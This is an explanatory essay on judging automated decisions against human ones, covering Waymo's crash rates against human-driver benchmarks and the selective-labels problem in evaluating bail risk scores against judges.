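In 2016, it looked impractical to test driverless cars for enough miles to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Using the formula behind the rule of three, it calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. Showing a 20% improvement would take more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of continuous driving by 100 cars at 25 miles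 per hour. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so Kalra and Paddock calculated that detecting a 20% improvement in injuries would take only 161 million miles. They concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving before putting the cars into public use. They were right about deaths, given the fleets of the time. Google's project, now Waymo, later put its cars into service and accumulated the miles while carrying paying passengers.

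By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares their crashes on surface streets with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
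| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals are based on approximate crash counts implied by Waymo's figures: 3 serious crashes against the 58 expected from the human benchmark, 183 injury crashes against 1,024, and 80 airbag crashes against 437. They are calculated with the exact Poisson method, a standard method for rare events, and account for chance variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for error in the benchmark. The gaps are clearly too large to be explained by chance.

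Data from a single city can be too sparse to support a comparison. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, which it lists on its website as a 100% reduction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its crash rate at 0.35 per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.22. People driving the same distance at the benchmark rate would be expected to have about two serious crashes, with about a 15% chance of having none. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, but over 67.1 million miles, which puts the upper bound at 0.04 against a benchmark of 0.15. Both records amount to a 100% reduction, but only the one from Los Angeles is much evidence that Waymo's rate of serious crashes is below the human benchmark.

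Waymo says it has also driven too few miles to compare fatal crashes, which it doesn't report as a separate category. Its total is now close to 275 million miles, but even with no deaths, that distance would show only that its cars were no worse than the national average. Showing that they are safer may take fewer than 11 billion miles, though. If they have 80% fewer deaths per mile than average, an exact version of the same test would probably show that their death rate is below average after about 580 million miles.

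The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It covered crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. Collision Repair Mag gives the counts as 64 crashes in almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles and 900,509 in about 222 billion human miles. The rates were 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). With only 64 Waymo crashes, the 95% interval for that reduction runs from about 60% to 76%.

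The institute's measurement was not fully independent, because it relied on Waymo's own mileage figures and on crash reports that the companies filed. But the institute's researchers decided themselves which crashes to count.

### Disputes over the human benchmark

With differences this large, the remaining argument is mostly about the human side of the comparison. Kalra and Paddock had warned that the human rate is uncertain too, because many crashes go unreported and driving keeps getting safer. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

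Neither comparison covers freeways. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo compares its cars with human crash rates for the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This is a looser match than Quartz suggests when it describes the human drivers as "traveling identical routes". Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Its cities also have little snow. These limits don't undermine the result for the streets Waymo serves, but the result gives no basis for claims about freeways or snowy winters.

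Until a rule change in June 2025, American regulators required companies to report almost any contact involving a self-driving car, including scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that cause injuries or more than roughly $1,000 in damage. Comparing the raw totals would therefore have made the machines look much worse than they were. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates and incidents that were off public roads, happened under manual control or weren't really crashes. They then read the remaining 736 reports, from several companies, and judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of the incidents.

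The researchers acknowledge that this judgment is subjective. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar standard, and the model classed 26.8% of the same kind of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its advantage would shrink from 68% to about 61%. The advantage would disappear if the count were about 200 crashes rather than 64.

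Mixing units can also distort the comparison. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a robotaxi company usually has only one of its vehicles in each crash. Nationally, human drivers have 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so an analyst who compares a company's rate of crashed vehicles with the national crash rate makes its cars look about 1.7 times as bad as they are.

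The federal government estimates that about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises its human injury benchmark to account for the missing 32%. The national estimate may be wrong for San Francisco or Phoenix, but removing the adjustment altogether would only reduce Waymo's advantage in injury crashes from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

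The results by city suggest that reporting affects the comparison more in some places than in others. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate below the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but over about 555,000 miles, where one crash more or less would change the result completely. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. That seems plausible, because San Francisco is Waymo's best city for injury crashes in the company's own figures, with a 90% reduction. But the two results cover different years and different kinds of crash, so comparing them can't show whether reporting is the cause.

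A robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger has nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among the more severe crashes in that study, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. This correction applies to how often a crash injures someone, so it can't be subtracted directly from Waymo's reduction in injury crashes per mile. Waymo's best reply is that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by the same 82%.

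Some errors make the machines look worse than they are. Companies often tow a robotaxi that can't resume driving, even if the damage is light, so counting every tow as a sign of a severe crash overstates severity. In Jang's data, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When only tows of the other vehicle counted, no severe reversing crashes remained.

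The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA called that safety bar "way too low" in a headline. Waymo answers that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Someone deciding whether to allow robotaxis should care about the drivers they would replace, but these data don't test whether robotaxis are better than careful drivers. Still, if careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be about 64% lower than theirs.

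Car design may also account for some of the difference, since Waymo's vehicles are newer than most. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo driving with claims for human-driven models from 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than these newer cars, and 92% fewer than human drivers overall.

All of these results are for Waymo. The IIHS data also included driverless crashes by Cruise, but Cruise didn't publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people on the streets they serve is strong, but we can infer almost nothing from it about a competitor's cars. IIHS wants better federal data before the industry expands much further, because its researchers had to sort the crashes by hand and can't keep doing so as the fleets grow.

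## How can a machine be scored when human decisions hide the outcomes?

Car crashes are visible whoever is driving, but a bail judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. If the judge releases a defendant, the court later learns whether they returned for trial and whether the police arrested them again, but if the judge jails them, nobody learns what they would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome they use to train or score an algorithm.

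The problem affects only disagreements in which the machine would have approved someone whom a person refused. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls facing it as a graduate student while advising a company about very small loans. If a loan officer had approved someone whom the algorithm would have refused, the repayment record showed which was right, but if the officer had refused the applicant, there was no loan and therefore no record. Similarly, researchers can check a bail algorithm where it is stricter than the judge, but not where it is more lenient.

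### Ten defendants

Suppose ten defendants come before a judge. An algorithm has only their criminal records, but the judge also hears that four of them have threatened a witness. These threats are not in any database.

| Defendants | Record | Threatened a witness? | Judge | Algorithm | Behaviour if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Short | No | Release | Release | No new crime |
| 2 | Long | No | Release | Jail | New crime |
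| 4 | Short | Yes | Jail | Release | New crime |

A researcher who scores the algorithm and the judge on the six released defendants will find the algorithm right about all six and the judge right about four. But across all ten defendants, the judge is right about eight and the algorithm about six. The algorithm would release four people who go on to commit crimes, while the judge released two.

But the researcher can't see how the four people in the last row would have behaved. If all four were harmless, the court's records would be the same, but the algorithm would be right about all ten defendants and the judge about only four. Collecting ten thousand more cases of the same kind wouldn't show whether the algorithm or the judge is better.

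Researchers often fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. This assumption, known as selection on observables, would be reasonable if the judge had considered only the criminal record, or had also considered something irrelevant, such as a defendant's clothes. It fails here because the threats both affected the judge's decision and predicted crime.

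Unrecorded circumstances can also make released defendants look safer than they are. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues noticed that magistrates seemed to grant personal bonds to people whom immigration authorities wanted held, apparently expecting those authorities to deal with them. An algorithm trained on such cases might rate these defendants as low risk only because they had stayed in custody. The researchers left cases with holds out of their main dataset.

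### Lenient and strict judges in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made the best-known attempt to get around this problem, called selective labels, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2017 working paper published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018. They point out that older studies of experts and formulas, including the work of Dawes, Faust and Meehl, largely ignored the problem, so it is hard to know how far to trust those studies' results.

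The researchers had data on all arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. A judge had to make a release decision in 758,027 of these cases. After setting some cases aside for a final check, the researchers used 443,751 to build the algorithm and 110,938 to test it. The algorithm used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including any past failures to appear in court, but not race. It could learn only from the defendants whom judges had released, 73.6% of the total.

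New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court, so the researchers trained the algorithm to predict that. The reduction in "crime" they report for New York therefore means fewer missed court dates. The judges used as the human baseline already received a recommendation from a six-item checklist, so their decisions were not unaided.

Among released defendants, the algorithm had an AUC of 0.707. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this figure doesn't show whether the algorithm could improve on the judges, because that also depends on how well the judges already rank defendants by risk. Even an excellent algorithm would add nothing if their ranking were perfect, and a poor one would help if they released people at random.

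The result for the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated most likely to miss court is more telling. Judges released 48.5% of them, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. This still doesn't prove that the judges were mistaken, because they may have known the risk and released these defendants anyway out of reluctance to jail anyone.

The researchers compared judges with one another to separate error from leniency. Which judge hears a case in New York depends mostly on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, almost as if cases had been assigned at random. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, while the strictest fifth released about 61%.

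These differences made it possible to use a method called contraction. The most lenient judges release about 83 of every 100 defendants, and the court learns what all 83 do. The next most lenient group releases about 76 out of a similar 100. The researchers let the algorithm jail the seven riskiest of the 83, which leaves 76, and count how many of those missed court. They compare that number with how many missed court among the 76 whom the second group released. Judges released everyone in both counts, so the researchers don't have to guess any outcomes.

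The second most lenient group of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient group and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of extra people to jail, the reduction would have been 20.1%. It could have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more. Averaged over all four stricter groups, the algorithm's reduction was about 76% larger than the judges'.

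The comparison would be unfair if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting hidden danger, because the algorithm benefits from their decisions about the first 17 people to jail. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a model only on defendants whom the lenient judges had released. If those judges did have this skill, the model would have underestimated the risk of defendants whom stricter judges had released, but its predictions were about right.

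Contraction provides strong evidence that judges were jailing the wrong people at the margin. But it compares strict judges with a combination of lenient judges and an algorithm, so it doesn't test the algorithm alone. It also covers only decisions to jail more people, whereas a court might want to use an algorithm to jail fewer.

### The famous figures and their assumptions

The study's best-known results come from a more ambitious simulation in which the algorithm ranked all the defendants and released those with the lowest predicted risk. At the judges' release rate, this reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could keep failures to appear at the same level while reducing the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%, or by about 42%.

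Judges had actually jailed some of the people released in this simulation. The researchers gave them the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released, so the figures depend on selection on observables. Kleinberg and colleagues explain the danger with an example much like the ten defendants above. If judges always jail young people with a certain gang tattoo, and the data don't include tattoos, the simulation will treat them as if they were as safe as young people without the tattoo.

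They therefore also tried a pessimistic assumption, that everyone whom even the most lenient judges would jail would miss court if released. The estimated reduction in failures to appear fell to about 14%, and the estimated reduction in jailing to about 19%. Much of the benefit remained because it came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, whose outcomes are on record. The lower figures are a safer summary of the evidence than the famous ones, but they too depend on lenient and strict judges having seen similar defendants.

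All of these figures assume that judges would follow every recommendation. The researchers made this assumption to gauge the possible benefit, and said that only trials could show what would happen in practice.

They also tested whether the judges' extra information was useful. They built a formula that copied the judges' decisions using recorded facts alone, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians, and used it to choose whom to jail in the contraction test. At the second group's jailing rate, the formula cut failures to appear by 13.4%, compared with the judges' 9.9%. What the judges added to the recorded facts seems to have made their decisions worse on average. The opposite happens with the ten defendants, whose threats to witnesses were decisive.

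The researchers found smaller gains in records of 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. The algorithm reduced crime by 18.8% at the same release rate, or jailing by 24.5% at the same crime rate. Here "crime" included new arrests as well as missed court dates. But the data didn't identify the judges, so the researchers couldn't use contraction, and the national figures depend on filled-in outcomes.

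### When judges have other aims

A judge who seems bad at preventing one outcome may also be trying to achieve something else. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term omitted-payoff bias for the error researchers make when they leave out something the decision-maker values. An algorithm could then improve the outcome they measured while worsening another. Researchers would still face this problem even if they knew what every jailed defendant would have done if released.

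The researchers checked for several such aims, including preventing violence, which New York judges might have considered whatever the law said. Defendants who were likely to miss court were also more likely to be arrested for other crimes, and releasing people by their predicted risk of missing court would have reduced arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. When the researchers trained the algorithm to predict those crimes instead, the reduction was 57.3%.

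Judges might also have been trying to limit racial disparities. Members of minority groups made up 88.9% of the people the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the algorithm would have jailed. The algorithm kept almost all of its advantage when it was prevented from jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges did. A shortage of jail space did not explain the results either, because the gains were similar when the algorithm had to match the city's release rate in every three-month period.

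Some judges may have meant to keep a defendant in jail but set bail that the defendant managed to pay. That can't explain why judges released some of the riskiest defendants without any bail, and 59.2% of those defendants failed to appear.

The data didn't include jobs or family circumstances, so the researchers relied on an experiment from 1981 to address these factors. Eight of 16 Philadelphia judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on statistical predictions, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the advice. This is their weakest test, because the judges may simply have deferred to the guidelines.

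Together, the tests make it unlikely that other aims explain the whole gap, but they can't rule out an aim that nobody measured. The researchers chose bail partly because the law gives judges a narrow task. Criminal sentences are also meant to deter and punish, so an algorithm that predicted reoffending better than a judge might still choose worse sentences.

Another measure of fairness gave a less reassuring result than the racial composition of the jail did. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, built a similar algorithm using New York cases from the same five years. They compared white and Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again if released. At the city's usual release rate, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for the white defendants.

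### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

To make that comparison, Arnold and colleagues needed to know how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They imagined a judge who releases almost everyone. If this judge is assigned cases at random, the outcomes of the released defendants will be close to what they would be if all defendants were released. New York has no such judge, so the researchers compared judges with different release rates and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

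Suppose judges who release 70% of defendants find that 20% of those released miss court or are arrested again. For judges who release 80%, the figure is 23%, and for those who release 90%, it is 26%. A straight line through these points reaches 29% at a release rate of 100%. That implies a rate of 56% for the people whom the 90% judges jail, because

(0.29 − 0.9 × 0.26) / 0.1 = 0.56.

If the true trend curves upwards and reaches 32% instead, the same calculation gives 86%. A small error in extending the trend can therefore cause a very large error in the estimate for people in jail.

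This method gives a single estimate without requiring a theory of how judges decide, or even that judges agree about which defendants are riskier. But it requires cases to be assigned to judges almost at random, and enough very lenient judges to keep the extrapolation short. Arnold and colleagues had 268 judges and 595,186 cases. Their correction raised the estimated racial gap modestly, from about 6.7 points using released defendants alone to 7.9.

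In later work, the correction also improved an algorithm's predictions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used extrapolation to build a risk score that treats equally risky white and Black defendants alike on average. They estimate that its mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, was 12.1% lower than a conventional score's. This version of the correction works only for scores that add up weighted inputs. These include the most widely used bail scores, but not the more complex algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues tested.

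Variation between judges doesn't help with defendants whom every judge jails. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may not be eligible for release. They suggest treating the experts' decision as the correct answer wherever the experts almost always agree. In a partly simulated version of the Allegheny County hotline data, this exposed serious errors that didn't show up when they scored the model on observed outcomes alone. With the real data it made little difference, because there were few calls that staff almost always chose not to investigate.

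Filling in the hidden outcomes with decisions that experts agree on can stop a model from making absurd predictions about cases missing from its training data. But it can't show that a machine outperforms the experts on those cases, because it treats the experts' decisions as correct. De-Arteaga and her colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a bias.

### Bounds instead of a single figure

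When nobody can justify a single estimate, researchers can report the range of answers that fit the data. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, provide a general way to do this. For defendants with the same recorded characteristics,

risk for everyone = risk among the released + share jailed × gap,

where the gap is how much riskier the jailed defendants are than the released ones. The researcher doesn't know the gap but can set limits on it.

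If judges jail 30% of a group of defendants and 20% of those they release miss court, the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the jailed defendants would have missed court, to 44%, if all of them would have. If the researcher assumes that the jailed defendants are at least as risky as the released ones but no more than twice as risky, the range narrows to between 20% and 26%. Randomly assigning cases to judges can narrow the range without that assumption. If one lenient judge jails only 10% of the defendants assigned to them, that judge's cases alone give a range 10 points wide.

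Rambachan and colleagues point out that some earlier studies of bail algorithms, including the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, had in effect reported one point from such a range. With their own method, readers can see the assumptions and how much the answer depends on them. They applied it to loan applications at an Australian bank, where a credit score seemed more accurate for people with higher incomes. They calculated how different rejected applicants would have to be for that gap to disappear, and left readers to judge whether that was plausible. The disadvantage is that the range may be too wide to show whether the machine or the person is better.

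*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) took a related approach to bail. It assumed a hidden yes-or-no factor that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour, then recalculated the results for different strengths of that influence. It also looked separately at judges who already followed the proposed rule in nearly 80% of cases, because few outcomes in their cases had to be estimated. The estimated rate of missed court dates was again around 12% to 14%.

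Bounds can also apply directly to the difference between a person and a machine. If a miss counts as 1 and a false alarm as ℓ, D'Amour shows that, without further assumptions or recorded characteristics to narrow it, the range for the difference in risk has a width of

(1 + ℓ) × share of cases in which the person jails and the machine releases.

Each of these cases is either a miss by the machine, with weight 1, or a false alarm by the person, with weight ℓ. For the ten defendants, with both errors weighted equally, the width is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. As before, at the extremes, the algorithm might make two more errors than the judge or six fewer. A machine that would rarely release someone whom the judge would jail is therefore much easier to assess than one that often would.

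A randomised trial still leaves some outcomes hidden if the judge makes every decision, as in Dane County. Because the risk score was provided at random there, the cases with and without it had about the same number of would-be offenders. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore estimate how the score changed the judge's errors, but they could only put bounds on how well it would have done on its own. D'Amour explains that combining the two groups of cases gives tighter bounds than using either alone.

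Wide bounds can still support a firm conclusion. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) consider whether an existing algorithm could be replaced by one that is more accurate for two groups of people and no less fair. They assume that the existing algorithm's decision was correct wherever the outcome is missing, which is the assumption most favourable to it. If an alternative still does better, it would do better whatever the missing outcomes were.

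This result requires no assumption about why judges released some people and jailed others, but it depends on particular definitions of accuracy and fairness, and on having seen both good and bad outcomes for every kind of recorded case. Even if no alternative beats it, the existing algorithm might still be a poor one. Liu and colleagues can cover more definitions and give exact answers if they assume selection on observables, meaning that judges saw nothing important that the data omit.

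### Patients and strikes

Hospitals have the same problem when doctors decide whom to test. Rambachan and colleagues give the example of a tool that predicts heart attacks, for which diagnoses are recorded only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. If the tool would have skipped a test that the doctor ordered, researchers can use the result to check which was right, but they have no result for a patient whom the tool would have tested and the doctor sent home untested.

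Researchers can look at what happened to untested patients later, but they will miss any who go to another hospital or recover without learning that they were ill. The day or shift on which a patient arrives can sometimes substitute for random assignment to a judge, because some staff order more tests than others. Hospitals can also test a random sample of the patients whom doctors would normally send home. Courts mostly lack this option, because releasing a random sample of defendants whom judges consider dangerous is much harder to justify.

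Military strikes can hide even more of the outcomes. Suppose a machine labels 100 people as fighters and an army kills all of them. Investigators identify 20 of the dead and find that 15 were fighters. If nobody checks the other 80, the true share of fighters could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. An official who counts all the unchecked dead as fighters will report 95%, but 80 of those 95 percentage points rest only on the machine's labels.

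Releasing a defendant shows how that person behaves, but sparing someone doesn't reveal whether they were a fighter. Contraction would therefore fail even if an army randomly assigned similar cases to cautious and aggressive commanders, because the cautious commanders' decisions wouldn't show which of the people they spared were fighters. Investigators could narrow the range by checking a random sample of the people killed, and could look for missed fighters by checking a sample of those the machine didn't flag. Checking only the cases that are easy to investigate could give a misleading answer, since they may differ from the rest.

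## Do risk scores decide better than judges?

Courts use similar risk scores for bail and sentencing, but prediction is a much larger part of the bail decision. A bail judge is mostly supposed to consider whether a defendant will return to court and avoid a new arrest. A sentencing judge also considers what the offender deserves, whether the punishment will deter other people and whether to show mercy. If judges knew for certain who would reoffend, bail decisions would become fairly easy, but two reasonable judges could still disagree about a sentence. Researchers can therefore test whether using a score would lead to better bail decisions than judges make, but they have no equivalent way to determine the right sentence.

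### Lay people against COMPAS

The best-known comparison between people and a risk score tested lay people rather than judges. In 2018, Dressel and Farid recruited participants online, gave them short descriptions of defendants and asked them to predict who would reoffend. The participants' predictions were about as accurate as those of the COMPAS risk score.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and found that the tie between people and algorithms depended on the experiment's design. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right. Without that feedback, people did considerably worse. The algorithms also outperformed people when the case descriptions were longer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the original tie was probably an artefact of the feedback.

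Judges have neither of these advantages. They learn late, or never, what a defendant went on to do, and they have to pick the useful facts out of police reports, victims' statements and whatever happens in the courtroom. But they have experience that online volunteers lack, and some of what they hear in court is informative. The COMPAS experiments therefore can't establish whether judges do better or worse than the score.

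COMPAS and its competitors appear to be modest predictors. A review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. An AUC of 0.7 means that, given one defendant who goes on to misbehave and one who doesn't, the score will rank the harmless one as riskier about three times in ten. The machine-learning algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues built for New York had a similar AUC of 0.707. Most tools that courts use add up a few weighted facts about the defendant. COMPAS is proprietary, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it works in a similar way. A more complex model may not predict much better with so few facts about each defendant.

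Much of the argument about COMPAS has been about race, and it depends on which measure of fairness people use. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A would reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. A score flags 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, and 60% of those flagged in each group would reoffend. Flagged people are then equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to, a property called predictive parity. But the score has flagged 20 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend (40%), and only 8 of the 80 in group B (10%).

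If groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't give them both the same error rates and the same chance that a flagged defendant reoffends. The same arithmetic applies to a judge's rulings, so a claim that a score is "fairer than a judge" is incomplete unless it names the measure of fairness. A review of 11 studies found that pretrial tools predicted about equally well across racial groups in most of them, though three reported worse predictions for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that this finding rests on predictive parity, and that comparing error rates might have given a different result.

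### Two studies of real bail decisions

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that adopted pretrial risk scores early. The judges see the algorithm's recommendation and often override it. The researchers wanted to know whether these overrides use information the algorithm lacks or just reintroduce human error.

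To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they found the cut-off at which the algorithm would also release 80%, and estimated how many of those people would miss court or face a new arrest. Some of those people had actually been jailed, so the estimate relied on extrapolating from lenient judges, much as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did in New York. If the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, the judge was worse than the algorithm at picking whom to release.

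On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Ninety percent did worse than the algorithm, while the remaining 10% did better.

Angelova and colleagues then trained a formula to copy the judges' rulings from recorded facts, as Goldberg had done with clinicians. Only the best judges outperformed the formula's copy of them; the rest did worse. So what a formula leaves out of a judge's reasoning can be knowledge or noise, depending on the judge. This is the best evidence so far on the broken-leg objection, and it supports the objection for the best judges but counts against it for the rest.

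The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so a court couldn't identify its better judges by counting overrides. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The stronger judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the number of judges at 62, so the top tenth is about six people, which I think is too few to base a hiring policy on.

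The Dane County trial tested whether judges do better with a score than without one, which this study couldn't do. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests. In each case, the judge had an even chance of receiving the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation. Seeing the recommendation made judges about 5.6 percentage points more likely to rule in line with it. But the share of wrong rulings didn't change, and there was no statistically clear effect on either kind of error, for men or women, or for white or non-white arrestees.

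Following the score alone would have led to needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge's decisions did. The score's overall error rate was also clearly higher than the judge's for non-white arrestees. The researchers gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and its decisions were also harsher than the judge's in every group they examined. Llama 3 is far behind current models, but a better model would still have only the same few facts about each arrestee. These results come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method rather than as final findings.

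| | Angelova and colleagues | Ben-Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Large mid-Atlantic city | Dane County, Wisconsin |
| Source of the comparison | Near-random assignment of cases to judges | Random provision of the score |
| Decision | Release or detain | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Misconduct in the main analysis | Missed court date or new arrest | New crime |
| Judge with score against judge alone | Not tested | No clear difference |
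| Score alone against judge | Score better than 90% of judges who had its advice, at equal release rates | Score gave more needless cash bail, at its own threshold |

### Why the results differ

The two studies used different scores and estimated different quantities, so their opposite findings on whether the algorithm beats judges don't necessarily conflict. The difference in thresholds probably matters most. Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm exactly as lenient as each judge, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues used the recommendations as given, which were harsher than the judge's rulings. A score can rank people better than a judge does and still lead to worse decisions if someone has set its threshold too low.

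Suppose 25 of 100 arrestees would commit a new crime if released.

| | Judge | Score at its own threshold | Score at the judge's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given cash bail | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Cash bail, would have offended | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Cash bail, harmless | 12 | 25 | 10 |
| Released, new crime | 17 | 10 | 15 |
| Total errors | 29 | 35 | 25 |

An analyst could honestly publish either of two comparisons between this score and the judge. At its own threshold, the score makes more errors than the judge and needlessly sets bail for twice as many people. When the threshold is adjusted to match the judge's bail rate, the score makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it is better under every loss function.

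Nobody has shown that the Dane County score was merely stricter than the judge. If it were, it should also have missed fewer crimes, and the data didn't clearly show that it did. The score may have been weaker than the algorithm in the other study, or the judge may have been better. Skill varied so much among the city's judges that a trial in a single county could easily involve a judge who outperforms the score.

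The two studies also use loss functions differently. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they don't have to say how bad needless detention is compared with a missed court date, but they also can't say whether the judges' release rates were sensible. Ben-Michael and colleagues let the rate vary, so they have to weigh the two errors against each other, which is where their ratio of 1.78 comes from.

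The two studies' findings about judges and scores working together don't conflict. When shown the recommendation, the Dane County judge followed it about 70% of the time, but there was no clear sign that the judge overrode it in the right cases. Most of the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues made their decisions worse by overriding the algorithm. The researchers never observed those judges working without the algorithm, so they can't say whether having it helped the judges.

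Ashesh Rambachan's 2024 re-analysis of the New York bail data suggests a narrower use for algorithms. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. Replacing the judges' decisions where those mistakes occur was an improvement, but whether replacing all their decisions would be better depended on assumptions about what the policy should value. In Dane County, too, the data supported showing the judge the score only for arrestees with many risk factors, and even that would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point. I think the evidence on bail supports correcting particular judges and kinds of case far more strongly than it supports replacing judges altogether.

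### Who gets the blame

Judges may depart from a good risk score because they worry about the consequences for themselves, as well as because they predict badly. If a released defendant commits a murder, everyone can see who signed the order, while jailing a harmless person never shows up as a mistake.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines this worry separately from prediction. Kentucky's bail judges already had access to each defendant's risk level. In June 2011, the state began recommending that they not set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so if judges cared only about the prediction, their decisions should have changed little.

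Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 50% relative to high-risk cases, for which leniency wasn't recommended. That figure overstates the recommendation's effect, because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some hadn't been doing. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases, based on the jump in rulings at the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation didn't change. After adjusting for this, Albright found that the recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

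Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors at all, and who were clearly low risk even without an algorithm. Judges seem to have become more lenient because they could now share the blame for a release with whoever designed the recommendation. Albright's results are consistent with that explanation, though they don't measure blame directly.

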